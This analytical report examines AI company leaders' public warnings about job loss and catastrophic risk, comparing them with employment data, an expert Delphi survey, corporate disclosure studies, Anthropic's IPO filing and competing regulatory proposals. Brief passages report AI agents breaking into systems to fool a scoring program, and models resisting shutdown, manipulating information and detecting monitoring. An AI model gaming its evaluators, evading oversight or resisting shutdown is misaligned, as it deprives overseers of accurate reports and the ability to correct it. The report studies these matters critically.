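So far the data support the optimists. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest four-week average on record.

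Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.6 million people American employers laid off for all reasons in September 2026. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October.

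Both counts rely on the reasons employers give. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or use AI to shrink a team without announcing layoffs.

The unemployment rate also makes the labor market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration could help explain the smaller labor force, so it isn't clear evidence of AI's effects.

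The evidence for Amodei's warning is stronger for young workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Digital Applied (2026) reports an earlier estimate that people of that age had become 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, though the result was only marginally significant.

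Older workers may suffer more after losing a job. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a more reassuring conclusion in July. He found that unemployment hadn't risen any faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He also found no occupation in the government's database in which Claude handled every task. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

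McCrory's result and the Stanford result can both be true, because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. If employers stop hiring beginners but keep their experienced staff, employment among young people will fall before unemployment by occupation rises.

Another study of nearly 22,000 American businesses, by the financial technology company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, points the other way. Businesses that spent more than $30 per employee a month on AI increased their staff by 10.2%, according to Tencent Technology. But growing companies have more money to spend on AI, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the hiring.

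Goldman explains why a large effect might come later. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, with most layoffs likely to come in a recession. If that is right, a calm job market in 2026 is weak evidence about the next few years, and nobody can properly test the forecast until a recession comes. Goldman doesn't expect one in 2027.

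The earliest date in Amodei's forecast, May 2026, passed without anything like the unemployment he described, but the latest is May 2030. In his own company's model, unemployment exceeds typical recession levels only in the extreme scenario, where it reaches 11.9%, still near the bottom of the range he predicted. That scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and very fast adoption by businesses. Anthropic did not estimate its probability, and some of the economists who reviewed the work thought it was better read as a thought experiment. The model also leaves out recessions, when Goldman expects the layoffs to happen.

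Some members of the public also expect something as drastic as Amodei does. When Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, about 10% gave answers consistent with the extreme scenario.

### Salesmanship on both sides

The "doom marketing" charge against Amodei has some logic, because an employer who hears that AI can do half of all junior office work may also think it is worth buying.

Reassurance can help sales too. Employers don't want to frighten their staff, and AI companies need the public to tolerate the technology. Amodei thinks hostility to datacenters is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* ("Anthropic CEO Amodei: AI may cause large-scale, long-term job losses"; 2026) cites a Business Insider report that linked the executives' softer tone to their companies' plans to sell shares. OpenAI was preparing to file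 for a listing when Altman said he was delighted to be wrong. Huang also gains if the public stays calm and companies keep buying chips.

The share sales explain Altman's change better than Amodei's, since Amodei repeated his warning in June, five months before Anthropic listed its shares. Altman could also have changed his mind for the reason he gave, that the job losses he expected hadn't happened. If critics treat both warnings and reassurances as marketing, nothing an executive says could count as evidence against their claim.

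In his June essay, Amodei wrote that he warns about job loss so that governments and companies have the best chance to prepare, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom." He said Anthropic helps customers find ways to do more with their existing staff rather than only cutting costs. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with different measures for different levels of unemployment.

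| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, which could hold shares in AI companies; temporary payments to displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits; payments for basic needs; rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly a universal basic income and taxes on AI use |

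The framework is good evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously. It includes details that would be useless in an advertisement, such as the discouraging results of Canadian and German trials of one of its proposals. Its first measures are also meant to start before any disruption is visible, because investment accounts need years to grow.

However, most of the early costs would fall on the government. Anthropic includes taxes on AI use only for the highest level of unemployment, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case. The rules on pace, which it wants to apply to every company, would cost Anthropic more because they could limit how quickly customers replace people with Claude. Anthropic also promised $200 million for research, though WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* noted that it gave few details at first.

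Altman proposed his best-known plan for sharing the gains from AI in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The plan would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Anthropic's investment accounts resemble this idea.

More recently, Altman has emphasized opportunity. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* that he argued in October 2026 that young people could benefit from the disruption by starting businesses with AI. This would help the people whose businesses succeed, but the rest would still need an income.

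### Telling sincerity from salesmanship

The companies' statements to customers would be better evidence of sincerity than their chief executives' statements to reporters. Anthropic's sales presentations and the targets it sets for its sales staff would show whether it really encourages customers to keep their workers. If its salespeople mainly promised savings on salaries, the public warnings would look much more like advertising.

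The companies' own hiring would also help show whether executives believe their forecasts. An executive who expects half of junior office jobs to disappear within a few years should already be changing how many juniors the company hires and what it trains them to do.

Publishing inconvenient research counts in Anthropic's favor, because a company that wanted to sell through fear would have had little reason to let McCrory contradict its chief executive. Anthropic had also published a milder account in January, based on 2 million conversations with Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). This evidence isn't conclusive, because calm findings can reassure investors while Amodei's warnings attract attention. Anthropic would be more convincing if it campaigned now, while unemployment is 4%, for a tax on AI use that it would have to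 pay.

Altman's sincerity is harder to judge because he changed his mind in the direction that suited OpenAI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which scenario is unfolding. If employment among young workers keeps falling and Altman says so while OpenAI is trying to sell shares, it will be much easier to believe that he was following the evidence in May 2026.

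## What companies leave out, measured against expert rankings

Amodei and Altman argue about job loss in public, but the largest AI companies hardly mention it in writing. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, only IBM acknowledged that AI could increase unemployment or inequality.

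The researchers wanted to know whether companies acknowledge the risks that experts consider most serious. They took the experts' views from a survey they had run a few months earlier.

### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

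For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. This threshold is much lower than extinction, and a very expensive cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

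The survey covered 24 risks. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

- Dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, hacking, designing weapons or self-copying (21.5% chance of catastrophe)
- Weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%)
- Power centralization, which is close to power concentration but also covers unfair sharing of AI's benefits (18.0%)
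- Competitive dynamics (16.6%)
- False information (12.8%)

The order within the top five means little, because their severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. In a separate question, all the experts could choose three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities were again among the five most common choices, but competitive dynamics and false information were not.

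The experts and executives agree about weapons but agree less about false information, which none of the five executives treats as a main danger. The experts did not rank misalignment among their top five risks, but they gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. Part of what executives call loss of control also falls under dangerous capabilities. The experts answered before the incidents of summer 2026.

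Axios reported that AI leaders privately fear a deadly pathogen most, and cited the survey's 12% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. That estimate assumes that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. It covers malware and autonomous weapons as well as engineered diseases, so it can't show whether the leaders are right to put a pathogen first.

The percentages are also more useful for comparing risks than for predicting disasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

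### How the researchers read the companies' documents

For the company study, Saeri and colleagues took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026. These included an annual report from every company, as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and safety policies.

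A keyword search found 7,085 passages that might discuss AI risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled each passage with any of the 24 risks it acknowledged, and a person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. In a check of 500 passages, the model's labels generally matched those of human coders at least as well as the coders' labels matched one another. The researchers also emailed the companies to invite corrections, but only 16 replied.

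A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. One sentence was enough, which makes a company's silence more striking. But the study can't measure emphasis, because a passing remark counts as much as a long safety policy.

### Results for large companies and AI developers

Even by this lenient standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none. The top 100 mentioned discrimination most often (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35).

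The second figure is weak evidence that these companies agree with the experts, because many of them were describing risks to themselves rather than warning the public about AI. PepsiCo, for example, warned that AI could help attackers create new malware.

The 13 developers of general-purpose AI bear more responsibility because they make the models. The table compares their statements with the experts' estimates of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. Severe harm is one level below catastrophic and includes, for example, losses of $100 million to $10 billion.

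| Risk | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it | AI developers that acknowledged it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4 | 4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53.4% | 0 | 0 |
| False information | 51.9% | 16 | 6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 35 | 8 |
| Power centralization | 49.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 46.9% | 3 | 1 |
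| Discrimination | 39.4% | 41 | 11 |
| Misalignment | 39.3% | 2 | 2 |

In the study's best-known comparison, 11 of these 13 developers (85%) acknowledged discrimination and only 2 (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, a single one changes either percentage by almost 8 points. The 13 include Apple, Samsung, the chipmaker AMD and China Mobile, which few people would call leading AI laboratories. Of the 13, this report follows the leaders of only Google and Meta.

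Only Google and IBM acknowledged misalignment. As an example, the researchers cite Google's statement in its 2024 safety framework that protecting people against misaligned AI might require additions to the framework.

### The gap for dangerous capabilities

Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 53.9% chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, the highest of the 23 risks compared. Only 4 of the top 100 companies acknowledged this risk, which tied it for 15th place among companies. Discrimination ranked first among companies but 13th among experts. The researchers left the welfare of AI systems out of the comparison because experts had interpreted the question in different ways.

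The researchers ranked all 23 risks by how often companies acknowledged them and by how harmful experts thought they were, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the exact reverse of the other. The score was −0.16, with an uncertainty range of −0.54 to 0.28, so companies showed no clear tendency to acknowledge the worse risks more often.

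Some of the gap for dangerous capabilities comes from overlapping labels. An AI system that helps someone design a virus could count under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 of the 13 developers acknowledged the latter. Labels don't explain nearly as well why none of the 13 developers acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher, was the only company in the whole sample to acknowledge competitive dynamics, warning that some vendors might "cut corners" to stay competitive.

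The experts thought discrimination and misalignment were almost equally likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm, so the contrast between them doesn't clearly show that developers chose the lesser danger. A better criticism is that misalignment is more specifically the developers' job. A bank can test a lending system for bias, but it can't retrain the underlying model if that model pursues the wrong goals. The experts rated developers' responsibility for misalignment at 4.9 out of 5, only slightly higher than the 4.6 for discrimination.

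Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report the risks that could hurt their finances and neglect those that would harm everyone else. Discrimination fits this explanation because it can lead to lawsuits. Power centralization also fits, because companies write annual reports for shareholders, who might do very well if their company became too powerful.

### What the count misses

The main weakness of counting documents is that it misses statements made elsewhere, as Meta's case shows. Zuckerberg has called concentrated power a bigger worry than the other risks people discuss, but his company scored zero on power centralization. His essay on the subject came out six months after the main search ended. The researchers also excluded interviews and speeches unless the company had published them as its official position, as well as model cards, in which developers describe individual models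 and often report safety tests.

The search may also have missed relevant documents. In his 2024 letter on open models, Zuckerberg described a system that pursues a goal at humanity's expense. That fits the researchers' definition of misalignment, but Meta isn't one of the two companies they credited.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are absent because none was listed on a stock market in December 2025. Adding them would narrow the gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic have written about misalignment at length and xAI's safety framework covers loss of control. If all three counted as acknowledging misalignment, the total would be 5 of 16 developers, or 31%. At least 69% would still have acknowledged discrimination, even if none of the three had ever mentioned it.

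The Future of Life Institute included all three in its summer and winter 2025 reviews. It found that Anthropic was the most forthcoming about extreme risks and that nobody at xAI except Musk discussed them. It also found that Google's corporate communications rarely mention extreme risks, which seems to conflict with the document study. Both findings can be right, because a company can acknowledge a risk in a single technical document without emphasizing it in its regular communications.

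Silence can also have causes outside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese government told the AI company DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. Its founder's silence about extreme risks is therefore weak evidence of what he believes.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the American public, it has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it hides something important. Outsiders can now compare these disclosures with Amodei's speeches. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 26, 2026 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks.

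*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI and also flies people into space, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, or at most 15%. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

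But length is a poor measure of concern. The same comparison includes a filing by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, with 50,400 words of risks. Lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong, since leaving out a risk could lead to a lawsuit and adding a paragraph takes little effort. Anthropic's list includes losing key staff as well as AI acting against humanity.

The filing is more useful for its detail. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which described the prospectus a month before its publication, reported that the filing mentioned models resisting shutdown and manipulating information. Anthropic also told investors that models may detect when people are monitoring them, which makes their safety harder to assess. These statements would easily count as acknowledging misalignment by the document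 study's standard.

Anthropic also admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. That counts against the idea that its interest in safety is only a sales technique, because a company confident that safety increased sales would have good reason to tell investors.

The filing differs from Amodei's public statements mostly in tone and precision. In January he wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species," according to Axios. In September he warned that a swarm might take over the internet within a year. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale," according to Ortutay. The company also warned that AI might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation and business.

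Some of this difference comes from the type of document. A risk section has to explain how an event would hurt shareholders, so it describes even a danger to humanity in terms of harm to the business. But Anthropic still chose how much weight to give each risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thought the company was trying to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

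Amodei can choose his subject in a speech, so a speech is better evidence of which danger he ranks first. Anthropic's filing is better evidence that the company considers a danger possible, because its lawyers had to be able to defend the wording. But the filing lists so many dangers that it's a poor guide to how the company ranks them.

The filing and Amodei's essays differ most over AI that builds better AI. As Mowshowitz reads it, the filing tells shareholders that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's essays treat the same process as a danger, and in November he proposed a legal limit on its speed. The two positions are consistent if the limit applies to every company, as he wants. Until it does, by the filing's account, Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals in the work he wants governments to slow down.

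## Whether the emphasis fits company interests and regulatory asks

A request to lawmakers commits a company more than a speech does, because lawmakers might grant it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Hassabis and Zuckerberg published detailed policy requests between June and August 2026. Those requests show whether the leaders want laws against the dangers they talk about most.

### Risks and requests, company by company

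| Company | Dangers its leader stresses | Main requests | Stressed danger without a specific law to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Loss of control, bioweapons, states that seize power with AI | Outside testing in four areas, government power to block releases, tighter chip export controls | The power of AI companies |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, concentrated power | One federal law in place of state laws on frontier AI, federal testing without power to block releases, tighter chip export controls | Concentrated power |
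| Google DeepMind | Bad actors, loss of control | An industry-funded standards body whose tests could become compulsory | None of his two |
| Meta | Concentrated power | No delays to releases, no limits on open-weight models, continued chip export controls | Laboratories that keep their best models to themselves |
| xAI | Annihilation, AI that learns to lie | Safety reviews by competitors, a court order against Colorado's AI law | Annihilation |

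Anthropic (2026) published its framework for lawmakers in June, alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would review the results, and developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

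In the essay, Amodei compared this system to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that isn't safe enough. Anthropic's framework is more tentative. It gives lawmakers a choice of enforcement systems, including one in which the agency could act only through the courts, and suggests they might start with a lighter one.

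The framework is also less developed on loss of control than on biology or hacking. Anthropic lists many ways to prepare for biological and cyber attacks, from stockpiling respirators to keeping spare equipment for the power grid, but admits that similar plans for loss of control are "less mature."

Its reporting rule might not even have covered the Hugging Face break-in a month later. Loss of control would count as a serious incident if it killed or injured someone. Deception by a model would count only if it subverted the developer's controls, materially raised the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and acted mainly to fool a scoring program, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in.

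OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) covers nearly the same dangers but would give the government less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI calls self-improving AI potentially the most important safety issue of the coming decade, but on this issue it mainly asks for better measurement.

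Hassabis modeled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their best models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, which Hassabis thought might be necessary because companies and countries were in an "extremely intense, multilayered" race.

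Zuckerberg objects to delays of that length. In the essay Meta published in August, he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger US leadership. He proposed giving the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials could repair critical systems before release. He also wanted to protect distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and opposed restrictions on foreign open models.

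Yet Zuckerberg did not ask for a law against what he called the most dangerous scenario, in which laboratories keep powerful models for themselves. With early access, officials would learn that such a model existed, but the laboratory would not have to share it with anyone else.

Musk has published no comparable plan. His proposal for reviews by competitors would involve government only as a last resort, and xAI's most concrete action on regulation in 2026 was suing in April to block a Colorado law against AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views" in AI systems. The US Justice Department later joined the suit, as Mekelburg reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. The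 suit fits Musk's fear of AI that learns to lie, but it does not address the risk of annihilation, which he puts at 10 to 20%.

### Concentrated power and jobs

Concentrated power is the clearest case of a danger that leaders stress without asking for a law to match. OpenAI's June proposal says safety rules shouldn't lock today's industry structure into law, but it doesn't limit how much AI one company may control. Amodei asked for legal limits on governments, but for companies he relied on the safety rules and better corporate governance. None of the four areas in Anthropic's framework covers a company using AI to gain power.

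An innocent explanation for the gap is that a test can show whether a model helps make a virus but not whether its owner has become too powerful. Lawmakers could still limit mergers or computing power, but these companies would be the obvious targets, which may be one reason they haven't asked for such limits.

OpenAI has published more about jobs. Its April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested ideas such as public wealth funds and shorter workweeks. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He objected that such large changes need political work that a list of ideas doesn't supply. Others Goldman interviewed thought that OpenAI deserved credit for putting the ideas on paper and that governments really were behind.

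### The July 2026 convergence

By mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had published detailed proposals within five weeks of one another. Axios found that all three wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, American leadership, and rules only for the most capable models. They disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body like FINRA.

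Altman preferred an international forum, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one of his models. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he had called for something like the IAEA at the Delhi summit in February. In July he added that the forum could guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing." Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can examine a nuclear enrichment plant, whereas companies train AI models in data centers where outsiders can observe very little.

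Competitors were unusually polite about Hassabis's plan. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the plan compulsory. Kahn warned that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never submit it, because the government wouldn't need to sell the model in the United States.

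One reason for the agreement may be that the US government had started to regulate without settled rules. A company that expects orders without warning has good commercial reasons to prefer a written procedure. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call."

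That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI published its proposal on June 2 and Anthropic followed on June 10, apparently a few days before the order. Hassabis had also spent months building support for his own. A more likely cause is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Amodei cited its hacking abilities as proof that it was time to go beyond disclosure laws.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body.

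### State laws and preemption

The companies agree less about state laws. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because he thought rules written before the risks were clear might miss the dangers that mattered. Musk said California should probably pass it, even though it could have covered xAI.

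California then passed a milder law in 2025, SB 53, which makes frontier developers disclose their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it and suggested later additions, such as more detail about tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill, according to Goldman. By June 2026, OpenAI was describing SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation for a federal law.

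OpenAI wants Congress to preempt these laws, or override them with federal law, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the specific duties the federal law covered. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that President Trump had urged Congress to override state rules. Anthropic was therefore disagreeing with the president while it was already fighting his administration in court.

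The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state laws quickly, whereas the tests, standards and auditors in OpenAI's plan would take years to develop. States could then lose their powers before the federal protections worked. According to Semafor, a bipartisan draft bill in the House would have overridden state laws on model development for three years while requiring safety audits and incident reports.

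The disagreement continued in Massachusetts, where OpenAI objected to a bill's AI provisions and recommended annual outside audits like those in Illinois instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI has also complained about a "patchwork" of state rules. Dealing with fifty sets of rules is a burden for all these companies, including Anthropic.

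### Political spending

Election spending shows which candidates AI companies and their executives support. Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation, was the largest AI political network in the 2026 elections. It planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

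Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safety rules. The group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but most of its other donors are secret. According to the tracker Citation Needed, Leading the Future's network has spent $37.6 million on races and Public First's has spent $23.3 million. Meta's committees held far more than they spent, and two that had $65 million between them were dormant.

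Brockman's $25 million donation to Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposals. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York politician who wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI later named as a model for federal law. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI's position may have changed after he gave it. Still, the donation is at least as good evidence of priorities as a policy paper.

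Anthropic's donation fits its regulatory requests much better. But Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting "very little in return" for their spending across 35 elections, and described the New York race as the only one up to June in which both sides had fought each other.

### Whether interest explains the emphasis

Critics often say that AI leaders stress whichever risks suit them. That is true only if leaders emphasize different dangers, the differences match their companies' interests, and those interests explain the differences better than the leaders' beliefs or outside events do.

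AI executives emphasize different dangers, but they also agree on a lot. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all warned about hacking and bioweapons in 2026, although their companies make money in different ways. Critics can answer that all three have an interest in selling access to closed models. Open-weight models threaten that business and are also harder to protect from misuse.

Meta is the best evidence that the differences in what executives emphasize follow their companies' interests. Fortune (2025) reports that Zuckerberg has said releasing Llama doesn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company doesn't rely on selling access to models. He also says more firmly than any other leader that open models make people safer. His defense of distillation would be especially useful to a company that wants to learn from stronger competitors.

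Meta's behavior supports this explanation too. Zuckerberg had argued since 2024 that openness was good for safety, but Meta later held back its newest models. Axios reported that Meta resumed open releases in August 2026, once its new laboratory was operating. Pausing while building a better product makes sense if openness is a way to compete, but it makes people less safe if openness protects them. Zuckerberg's own explanation in 2025 was that superintelligence raised new safety concerns, which could also justify the pause.

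Other cases are harder to judge because the companies have conflicting interests. SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic for computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), even though Musk has publicly criticized Claude. A critic can say he is undermining a competitor, but could also have said he was protecting a customer if he had praised Claude. Because company interests would fit either response, they don't explain why he chose criticism.

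A fairer test is to look for statements that a self-interested leader would probably not make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks a leader is equally likely to be worried or merely self-interested. A worried leader has a 95% chance of signing the DNA screening letter and a self-interested one has a 90% chance, because signing costs AI companies almost nothing. A signature then raises the chance that the leader is worried from 50% to only 51%. Suppose also that 40% of worried leaders but only 10% of self-interested ones would oppose the president on state laws. Opposing him would raise the chance that the leader is worried from 50% to 80%.

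By this standard, support for chip export controls is also weak evidence of concern, because a leader who cared only about profit could support them. Like DNA screening, the controls mainly burden others, namely Nvidia and Chinese laboratories that might compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They may still be good policy.

Anthropic's requests for outside testing and its refusal to drop its limits on military use are stronger evidence because both have downsides for the company. Anthropic also argues in its framework that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI also opposed blanket legal protection, which a company writing rules purely for its own benefit would probably have requested.

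Some warnings also predate the companies that now profit from AI. Musk's date from 2014 and Altman's from February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI launched. These warnings could still serve the founders' interests, since fear of bad AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI and could attract donors and researchers. But the founders held this view before they had a product to sell.

Executives' beliefs can also create their companies' interests, which makes the two hard to separate. If people who fear AI start a company to build it carefully, they will hire researchers who share their fears and look for customers who value caution. The company's interests will then come to match its founders' fears. This could explain why Amodei's warnings suit Anthropic so well, even if they are sincere.

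Events explain changes in executives' emphasis better than company interests do. Altman's list of dangers changed while OpenAI's interest in broad access stayed the same. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, and then endorsed Hassabis's standards body in 2026. Microsoft sold AI in both years, but the models became much more capable in between.

Company interests seem to explain the leaders' proposed remedies better than their fears. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both fear self-improving AI, but OpenAI would leave the final decision to developers, while Anthropic would let the government block a release. However, an honest disagreement about how much power a new agency should have could also explain this difference.

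### The regulatory capture thesis

According to the regulatory capture thesis, AI companies talk about catastrophe so that governments will write rules that protect them from competition. Large companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that testing would require. If compliance cost $25 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion.

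The rules could also hurt particular competitors. Hassabis's system would apply to both open and closed models, and companies would help fix serious problems found after release. That is harder for Meta because it can't recall an open model. OpenAI's proposal would bar US agencies from using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation, which could exclude many foreign models from government work.

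FINRA's record is another reason for suspicion. In the first year after it gained the power to restrict high-risk brokerages, it restricted none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it, according to Kahn. Its former enforcement chief said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay fines than to follow the rules. An AI standards body that depended on AI companies for funding might be equally lenient.

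However, the proposals exempt most small companies. Anthropic's rules would apply to a start-up only if it had trained a very large model and passed the threshold for revenue or research spending. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and wants a board with an independent majority. Anthropic suggests pooling the funding for evaluators and randomly assigning highly rated ones, so that companies couldn't choose a friendly one.

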